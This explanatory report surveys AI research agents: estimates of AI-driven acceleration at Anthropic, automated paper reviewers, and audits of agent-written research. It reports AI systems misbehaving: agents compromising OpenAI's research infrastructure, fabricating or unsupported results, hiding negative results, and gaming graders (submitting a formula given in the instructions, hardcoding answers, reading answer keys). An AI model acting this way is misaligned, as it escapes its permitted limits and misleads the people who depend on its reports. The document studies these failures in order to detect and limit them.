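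People also decide where the agents may run. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with more restrictions. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The following week, the share of graphics processors used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

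### When outsiders judge the work

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measure tasks that their own staff chose and their own software graded. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the study distinguishes getting experiments to work from producing research that an expert in the subject accepts. The share of merged code does not separate these two abilities.

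It can also be hard to establish how much of a discovery came from the model. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude did not start from the published literature alone. Penadés's test of Google's Co-Scientist raised a similar question about how much of the answer the researchers had supplied, but in that case critics could examine the documents he had given it.

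### How much faster the companies are moving

Agents could write most of a company's code without making its next model arrive much sooner. One estimate of their effect comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

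In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put the factor at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

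Even if staff estimate their own gains correctly, the company may speed up much less. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts become faster. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If half of the work becomes 12 times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.85 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Human code review is one part that has not kept up at Anthropic, and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

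In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

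METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It relied partly on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR put the overall speedup at a factor of about 2, but thought it could be from 1.3 to 3.

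Part of the evidence for this acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a document accompanying Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a factor of 1.7, and that METR's factor is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence from public models alone is also consistent with a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.

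METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, with a lot of uncertainty. If this share applies to the added speed, the contribution of AI comes to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Anthropic could therefore be improving its models almost twice as fast while AI alone accounts for less than a doubling. The company's August statement and METR's estimate are compatible on these central figures, but the same calculation gives 2.44 at the upper end of the confidence interval.

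Infobae also lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But progress could speed up further as Anthropic automates more research tasks.

Staff told METR that most of the progress came from people using AI as an assistant, and that few contributions so far were fully autonomous. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

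Other researchers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Even with the full data, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

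## Checking what the systems produce

Research agents can write papers faster than people can check them, so the AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory and ScientistTwo projects all used automated reviewers to score the manuscripts. This costs little, but the scores are based only on what the papers report. Other researchers have examined the code, data and logs behind such papers and found faults that someone reading only the paper would probably miss.

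### How Sakana's automated reviewer works

Sakana's Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS. It works in three steps:

1. The scaffold gives the model the paper and the guidelines, and tells it that the paper was submitted to a prestigious venue. The model lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
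2. The scaffold repeats this until it has five independent reviews.
3. In a sixth call, a model plays the area chair, the person who oversees the reviewers at a conference. It reads the five reviews, looks for a consensus and makes the final decision.

Using five reviews reduces the effect of chance on the decision. It can't correct a blind spot that all five share, which is likely when one model writes them all.

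To test the reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of papers rejected by the conference that the reviewer accepted. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of accepted papers that it rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the reviewer's success rates on the two groups:

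balanced accuracy = ((1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)) / 2

This is more informative than ordinary accuracy because conferences reject most submissions. A reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about 65% of the ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.50. (The Automated Reviewer's ordinary accuracy on these papers was also 65%.)

The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. The figures show how well one committee's decisions matched the other's.

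| Measure | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The model's training data may have included decisions on the older papers, so Yamada and colleagues also tested the model on papers from 2025, after its training cutoff. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, and they conclude that any earlier exposure to the decisions had little effect. The false positive rate rose from 0.45 to 0.52, but each figure has a margin of error of 0.10, so the increase could be due to chance.

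Yamada and colleagues say the Automated Reviewer performs on par with people. That is fair for balanced accuracy, but people and the model make opposite kinds of error. The human committees were strict, each rejecting about half of the papers that the other accepted, while the Automated Reviewer is lenient and accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejects. Yamada and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't exact, because the human figures come from NeurIPS papers and the model's from ICLR papers.

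### What a lenient reviewer lets through

Suppose an agent writes 100 manuscripts, of which 10 deserve acceptance by a conference's standard. With the rates for 2017–2024, the reviewer accepts 83% of those 10 and 45% of the other 90:

10 × 0.83 = 8.3 good papers

90 × 0.45 = 40.5 poor papers

8.3 / (8.3 + 40.5) ≈ 0.17

The automated reviewer accepts about 8 good papers and 40 poor ones, so only about one accepted paper in six is good. At their own rates, human committees would accept about 5 good papers and 15 poor ones, so one in four would be good. They would leave fewer poor papers to read but would also reject half of the good ones.

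The share of good papers among those the Automated Reviewer passes depends heavily on the share among those it receives. If about 35% of the papers it received were good, matching ICLR's acceptance rate, half of those it passed would be good. If only one in 100 were good, the share would fall to about one in 55. The rate for research agents may well be closer to one in 100, since Sakana's own team judged that none of the three papers it sent to the ICLR workshop met the main conference's standard.

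These calculations also assume that the reviewer makes the same errors on machine-written papers as on human ones. It may be even more lenient with machine-written papers, since a similar reviewer gave Agent Laboratory's papers far higher scores than PhD students did.

A lenient reviewer is still useful for discarding weak papers. In the example with 10 good manuscripts, it rejects about 51, of which fewer than two are good. Agents4Science, an online conference for AI-written research held in October 2025, used AI reviewers in a similar way. They cut 315 submissions to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. One of the three prizewinning papers investigated whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

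### Four pitfalls that a paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist for four kinds of poor practice. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers wrote the rules and made the data, they could control the difficulty and change one condition at a time.

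| Pitfall | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The system picked 4 of 20 datasets, seeing only coded names and the best previous scores | It favoured datasets with high previous scores, or the first few in the list |
| Data leakage | The researchers corrupted some of the correct answers | Neither system looked at the test data in training, but both sometimes created or cut down datasets without saying so in the paper |
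| Misusing metrics | The task allowed several suitable metrics | There was no sign of picking the most flattering one, but the order of the list affected the choice, and the systems sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for |
| Selective reporting | The researchers examined how the system chose which experiments to report | Both systems favoured experiments with strong test results, even when training or validation results were weak |

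In the leakage test, if 20% of the answers in the test set are wrong at random, even a network that has learned the rule perfectly will score only about 80%. A score well above that would show that the system had used the test answers.

Selective reporting was the clearest fault. It arises because both scaffolds let the model see test results when it chooses between experiments. Suppose ten versions of a program all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 2 points too high on average. A paper that reported only that score would show an improvement that didn't exist.

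Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these pitfalls. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated research.

Shah later described the faults more severely at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said the agents had fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint's main findings include undocumented synthetic data, which can mislead readers in much the same way, but not invented results. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously. Jeff Clune, who worked on the AI Scientist, said his team does not advise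 people to publish such systems' output as it is.

### Papers that passed automated review

The shapes task was artificial, and two systems are a small sample. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on real research, including Agent Laboratory and both versions of the AI Scientist. They reduced each of eight papers that ICML had named as outstanding in 2025 to a specification of its hypotheses, experimental design, metrics and main findings. Each system had to produce a full paper from each specification.

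Of the 48 attempts, three produced nothing and eight produced papers shorter than three pages. Three automated reviewers from a conference on AI scientists judged the remaining 37 and accepted 10. Half of the accepted papers came from Agent Laboratory, and none came from the second version of the AI Scientist.

Three human experts then reviewed each of the 10 papers, knowing that AI had written them. Their average ratings for every system fell between borderline reject and reject. In 59% of the reviews, the expert reported fabricated or unsupported claims, and this happened with all four systems that had papers accepted:

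| System | Reviews reporting fabricated or unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| AI Researcher (one paper) | 100% |
| Tiny Scientist | 67% |
| Agent Laboratory | 59% |
| CycleResearcher | 33% |

These are percentages of reviews, not papers, so they don't show how many papers contained such claims. CycleResearcher's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the system runs no experiments and any new experimental result in its papers would have to be invented. The reviewers may have missed some invented results, or its accepted papers may have contained few experimental results.

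The automated and human reviewers agreed fairly well on soundness (correlation 0.77) and on the significance of the contribution (0.84). Their overall ratings correlated at only 0.29, which could be chance with so few papers. People saw only the papers that the automated reviewers had accepted, so the study can't show whether the automated reviewers also rejected good ones.

Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that workflow design matters more than the amount of computation, because the cheapest system outperformed one that used 38 times as many input tokens. But the systems ran on different models, which could also explain the difference. Most used GPT-4o or o3-mini, which newer models have surpassed. Gusev and Bernal Neira also appear to list the study among tests that researchers have run only once.

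### Failures in 800 complete runs

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and examined everything the agents left behind, including logs, code and data. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what earlier work had established and what remained unexplained, without giving the paper's answer. Thirty of the tasks have a measurable target, such as the best published result, while the other 70 give the agent no score to guide it.

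Eight combinations of harness and model attempted every task once. Six used Claude Code, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two were Codex with GPT-5 mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This gave 800 rollouts, averaging 92 steps each.

Experts read rollouts, recorded whatever went wrong, and sorted the faults into 45 patterns. To apply these to all 800, Fei and colleagues built a judge agent that can open files and run code. They compared its labels with the experts' on 50 rollouts using Cohen's kappa:

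κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

Here p_observed is the share of labels on which the two agree, and p_chance is the agreement expected from guessing. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge agent had a kappa of 0.75 and found 81% of the failures that the experts had marked. A single call to Claude Opus 5 with only the transcript had a kappa of 0.53 and found 64%. As in the audit by Luo and colleagues, access to the files made faults easier to find.

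The judge reported 12,712 failures, or about 16 per rollout. These were some of the most common:

| Failure | Share of rollouts |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work but did not revise its conclusion | 82.5% |
| The report exaggerated the findings and hid negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusion did not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| The code did not do what the report described | 72.1% |
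| The agent took a shortcut or used a test that its result could hardly fail | 69.0% |
| No run supported a claim in the report | 60.5% |

Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the failures.

A good score did not guarantee a sound study. One task asked an agent to learn the solution of a differential equation from data. The instructions mentioned that the exact solution was sin(πx), so the agent submitted that formula without reading the data, and its error was close to zero. In another task, the agent had to search for an arrangement that would reduce errors in a quantum computer. It wrote a program that contained a real search but returned a stored answer by default, as a comment in the code explained. The grading program never changed that default.

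In a third case, the agent worked honestly but spent its effort on the wrong problem. Its score was the average of six sub-scores, one of which was −12.1. The agent correctly identified this in its log as the main weakness. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent went back to a problem on which it already beat the published result and raised that sub-score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added only 0.41/6, or about 0.07, to the average.

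The exact percentages are uncertain because experts did not confirm about one in seven of the failures that the judge reported in the validation sample. Fei and colleagues are also less certain about the most common failure, leaving a known flaw uncorrected, because it belongs to a group of patterns that the experts found harder to label consistently.

Stronger models made some kinds of error less often. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 rollouts with Opus 4.8, compared with 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max. But claims that the agent's own files did not support were about equally common across all eight combinations. The agents often described the work they had planned instead of the work they had done.

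Fei and colleagues attribute this to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same failures occurred in every combination. But no model ran in more than one scaffold, so their experiment can't separate the two. They also suggest having the scaffold reject a report until the agent has either fixed a flaw it found or changed the claim, but they did not test this.

### When agents receive criticism

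A review improves a paper only if the agent acts on it. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected both agent-written papers. The agents had six days, a $3,000 budget for model calls and access to several automated reviewers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team, reports that the automated reviews raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction.

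The agents also gave the most weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that one agent's self-review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision. It mostly returned a weak reject, while the human experts gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents spent less than half of their budgets, so lack of money doesn't explain why they didn't try something else.

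### A community of 936 agents

A larger experiment let agents criticise each other's work in public. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents on alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints. People chose the broad topics, computers and budgets, while the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments and posted 936 studies with code and data. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the resulting preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, as Soha notes in *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*.

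Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without seeing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Criterion, out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
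| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Maier reports that papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The experiment also gives reasons to distrust these scores. The Gemini judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only judge set-ups the researchers tried failed a basic check with scrambled words. The judges gave the agents their highest marks for matching claims to evidence. Yet of 552 agent abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a serious mistake about evidence, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect.

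A second comparison found a much larger gap in novelty, this time in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. About 90% of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The true gap is probably smaller, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, while the agent studies had not been selected in this way.

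In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In one test, referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. Their balanced accuracy was therefore

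(11/16 + 6/16) / 2 ≈ 0.53

which is barely better than chance.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees ran out of credit and had to stop, the agent editor inspected the code of three waiting papers and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

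Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Tests of major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Since about half of the major criticisms didn't overturn the main conclusion, a referee's objection to the text needs testing. The tests covered only results that a referee had already questioned, so they don't show that half of all the papers were wrong.

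Agents in this experiment corrected themselves more readily than Fei and colleagues' results would suggest. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. It may have helped that the laboratories gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results may not be directly comparable.

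Running code can't catch every error. Agents recalculated main findings from the saved output files, and every finding they checked came out the same. But in one study, an agent had plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Repeating that calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would produce the same graph.

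## How much the model contributes and how much the scaffold

Fei and colleagues could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Researchers can do this by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Running every model in every scaffold also shows whether some combinations work unusually well or badly.

The size of each contribution depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. Suppose two models average 30% and 70% on a set of tasks, and one scaffold always scores 10 points higher than another. Each model is then 20 points from the overall average, and each scaffold is 5 points from it. Statisticians compare the squares of such distances, so the model's share of the variance is

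20² / (20² + 5²) ≈ 94%

If the models average 48% and 52% instead, the model's share is 2² / (2² + 5²), or about 14%. The better scaffold adds 10 points in both cases. A small share for the scaffold therefore means that the scaffolds tested differed less than the models did, not that an agent could do without a scaffold.

### Three models in two simple loops

In the largest comparison so far, Ríos-García and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in April 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Each model ran in a ReAct loop and in a loop with structured tool calling, with the same tools and scoring.

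The tasks covered eight scientific domains. In four of them, the method is known and the agent has to carry it out: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict the energy of materials, and operating a real atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to infer the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the wiring of a network of resistors. The eighth, retrosynthetic planning, falls between these two groups. It requires the agent to search for a series of reactions that would make a target molecule from commercially available chemicals.

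Most domains have several levels of difficulty. The ion task, for example, has three to five candidate ions at the easiest level and 15 or more at the hardest. Tests use up a limited sample, so the agent can't try everything.

The table averages the published scores for whole tasks over 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, giving each combination equal weight. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Scaffold | Known method | Retrosynthesis | Hidden answer | All |
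|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 54.5 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tool calling | 55.0 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 30.9 | 38.7 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o | Tool calling | 24.5 | 44.0 | 2.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ReAct | 0.9 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Tool calling | 42.5 | 38.7 | 13.7 | 31.6 |

Claude had the highest average with both scaffolds, ReAct and tool calling. Switching between them changed its average by only about 4 points and GPT-4o's by about 2. But GPT-OSS scored almost nothing with ReAct and overtook GPT-4o with tool calling, with its score on the surface-building task rising from 0 to 100.

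Formatting errors probably explain much of this. About 41% of GPT-OSS's runs contained malformed output, such as a missing closing tag in the ReAct format, compared with 0.5% of Claude's. Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately left out common remedies, such as software that forces the model to use the right format or prompts it to try again. A more robust scaffold could therefore have made GPT-OSS look much better.

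### Estimating ability and dividing the variance

To find out why the models performed differently, the researchers wrote between 20 and 106 factual questions and 20 to 29 reasoning questions for each domain. One reasoning question, for instance, shows part of a molecule's spectrum and asks which interpretation is valid. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

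P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If aᵢ is 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. The researchers fitted this equation separately to the factual and reasoning questions, which gave each model a knowledge score K and a reasoning score R in every domain.

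They then used these scores to predict whether an agent would succeed at the research tasks. In simplified form, their equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + kK + rR + scaffold + tool detail + setting + task

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, where *p* is the probability of success. "Tool detail" is the length of the instructions for each tool, and "setting" is the domain and difficulty level. The weights *k* and *r* can differ between settings. The researchers tried eight versions of the equation and kept the one that best predicted results not used in the fit.

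Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the setting for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and tool detail for 0.1%. In an appendix that divides the variance slightly differently, knowledge and reasoning together account for 45.2%. In all eight versions of the equation, the scaffold, tool detail and a term separating whole tasks from individual steps together accounted for less than 4%.

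However, none of the eight equations lets the scaffold's effect vary by model. The 1.5% is therefore based on an average of GPT-OSS's large gain from tool calling and the other two models' small losses, which makes it a poor guide to choosing a scaffold for GPT-OSS.

Three models are also too few to establish that the trait labeled "reasoning ability" is really reasoning. Any other trait that differs between the models in a similar way, such as formatting reliability, would look like reasoning in the equation. On the ion task, for example, GPT-OSS answered 60% of the reasoning questions correctly and Claude answered 70%. Yet at the easiest level of the task itself, GPT-OSS scored 16, while Claude scored 60 with ReAct and 56 with tool calling. Something besides performance on the questions probably contributed to that gap. It is safer to conclude that the choice of model mattered far more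 on average than the choice between the ReAct and tool-calling loops.

### How the agents used evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a sample of runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment to an answer, and then link related steps. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time.

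In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. It stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53%, never revised a belief in 71%, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The appendix gives different rates for Claude and GPT-4o, which ignored evidence in 88% of runs and revised beliefs after contrary evidence in 4% and 1%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the agents often neglected evidence in both sets of figures.

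Two of Claude's runs are examples of this. In one, it requested a list of 20 molecules with the right chemical formula. The list included the correct answer, but Claude guessed structures one by one instead of using the list to narrow its choices. In the other, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote that its proposal therefore could not be right, then submitted it anyway. Fei and colleagues found the same behaviour in newer models, which often identified a serious flaw in their work but left the conclusion unchanged.

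Ignoring a result isn't always a mistake. Agents did it most often on tasks with a known method, in 82% of runs, and an unused tool output may be harmless on those tasks. The figures would be easier to interpret if we knew how often human chemists ignore results on the same tasks.

All the runs in this analysis used the ReAct loop, because it makes the model write down its reasoning. We therefore can't tell from the 68% figure whether the scaffold affects the use of evidence. To compare scaffolds, two experts marked the steps in 773 runs by Claude and GPT-4o. Most kinds of behaviour differed more between the models than between the scaffolds, but there were exceptions. The experts marked 240 planning statements by Claude with ReAct and 34 with tool calling, and 139 fabricated or unjustified statements by GPT-4o with ReAct and 28 with tool calling. They may simply have had more statements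 to mark with ReAct, because it requires written thoughts.

### Starting from part of a successful run

The researchers then started agents partway through tasks. They collected successful and failed runs of the same tasks and copied part of one run into a new agent's history, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The scaffold repeated the tool calls to put files and instruments in the right state, and the agent continued as if it had done the earlier work itself.

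Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate at training a program to predict the energy of materials, but did not help them identify molecules or ions, or plan a synthesis. Success on those tasks rose only when agents received nearly all of a successful run, which left them little work to do.

Ríos-García and colleagues treat this as an extreme form of scaffolding and conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a good start is not enough on the harder tasks. When agents trying to identify molecules or ions received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. Agents seem to have trouble abandoning a wrong idea after following it for many steps. A scaffold might help with this by using a tree search, which can return to an earlier version without the later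 mistakes. Neither of the loops in this study could do that.

The main limit on the study's conclusion is that both scaffolds were minimal. Each kept one continuous history and shortened old messages when it became too long. Neither had a tree search, a tournament between hypotheses, a shared memory or separate agents to criticise the work. The researchers acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve, not what is possible in general. They also counted tools as part of the environment, so the 1.5% excludes any effect of the choice of tools.

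The models are also older ones, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Newer models may make fewer formatting errors, which would reduce the difference between the two loops, or they may make better use of an elaborate scaffold.

### Newer models and larger searches in the AI Scientist

Sakana's evidence comes from a much more elaborate system, the AI Scientist. Yamada and colleagues ran it with many core models and scored the resulting papers with their Automated Reviewer. Papers written with more recently released models scored higher, and the correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). The reviewer scored the average paper from the newest models tested close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

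This is evidence that better models improve the output of a fixed scaffold, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The reviewer is lenient and reads only the text, so part of the rise could come from newer models writing more convincing papers about similar experiments.

Yamada and colleagues also varied the number of nodes in the search tree and found that larger trees led to higher-scoring papers. A larger tree also gives the model more attempts, so this result is weaker evidence for elaborate scaffolds than it is sometimes taken to be, even though the scaffold makes the search possible. To measure the value of the tree itself, the builders would have to compare it with the same number of attempts in a single line, or with several independent runs. The trend shows that the AI Scientist can turn extra test-time compute into better scores, but a simpler scaffold might do the same.

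### Fourteen pairs of model and harness

In October 2026, Lange and colleagues tested The Agentic Scientist with newer models and four coding harnesses. The harnesses Pi and OpenCode can run models from several companies.

| Harness | Models |
|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 |
| Pi | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
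| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash |

Each of the 14 pairs worked on five machine-learning problems, for a total of 70 research campaigns. One was to improve a method for tuning the settings of other programs, and another was to predict future frames of the video game Pong. Every campaign went through 20 rounds of ideas and experiments and ended with a paper, which the Automated Reviewer scored.

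Newer models generally produced higher-scoring papers, though this trend was clearer among the Claude models than among OpenAI's. The harness made little difference when the model stayed the same, and no harness was best with every model. OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A company's own harness gave its models no consistent advantage. Codex tied with Pi with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code ranked between OpenCode and Pi with Opus 5.

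Only three of the nine models ran in more than one harness, so the harness comparison uses 40 of the 70 campaigns. Each pair of model and harness attempted each problem only once. Small differences between harnesses could easily be due to chance, and a modest real advantage could go unnoticed.

The campaigns also provide a partial check on the Automated Reviewer, because each problem had its own numerical measure of performance. Lange and colleagues ranked the campaigns within each problem and found a correlation of 0.44 between the rankings by performance and by reviewer score, so performance accounts for about 19% of the variation in reviewer rankings. The reviewer's scores therefore reflect more than style, but they are a weak substitute for the measured results.

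This comparison agrees with that of Ríos-García and colleagues, although the two groups used different models and tasks. It also has a similar limit, because a harness is only one layer of The Agentic Scientist's scaffold. The layer above it, which the builders call orchestration, assigns hypotheses to parallel workers, passes results between them and checks their work against rubrics. All 70 campaigns used this layer, so they can't show how much it contributed.

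### The case for orchestration

Lange and colleagues write in their abstract that their ablations suggest reliable scientific autonomy depends on orchestration as well as on the model. The evidence comes from experiments in training a language model to solve mathematics problems. In its best run using Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the system raised accuracy from 52.7% to 71.9% on the problems it used for checking. On separate test problems, the best program scored 68.0% and the original scored 47.8%.

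Both ablations used three runs for each setting. The first changed the number of parallel workers. Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but four did not reliably improve the final result, perhaps because they tried similar ideas. The second turned off sharing between two workers, which slowed the search without significantly changing the final scores.

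With so few runs, the absence of a significant difference says little. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Even if all three runs with sharing had beaten all three without it, a two-sided rank test that counted each run once would give

p = 2/20 = 0.10

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so such a test could not have detected even a consistent benefit.

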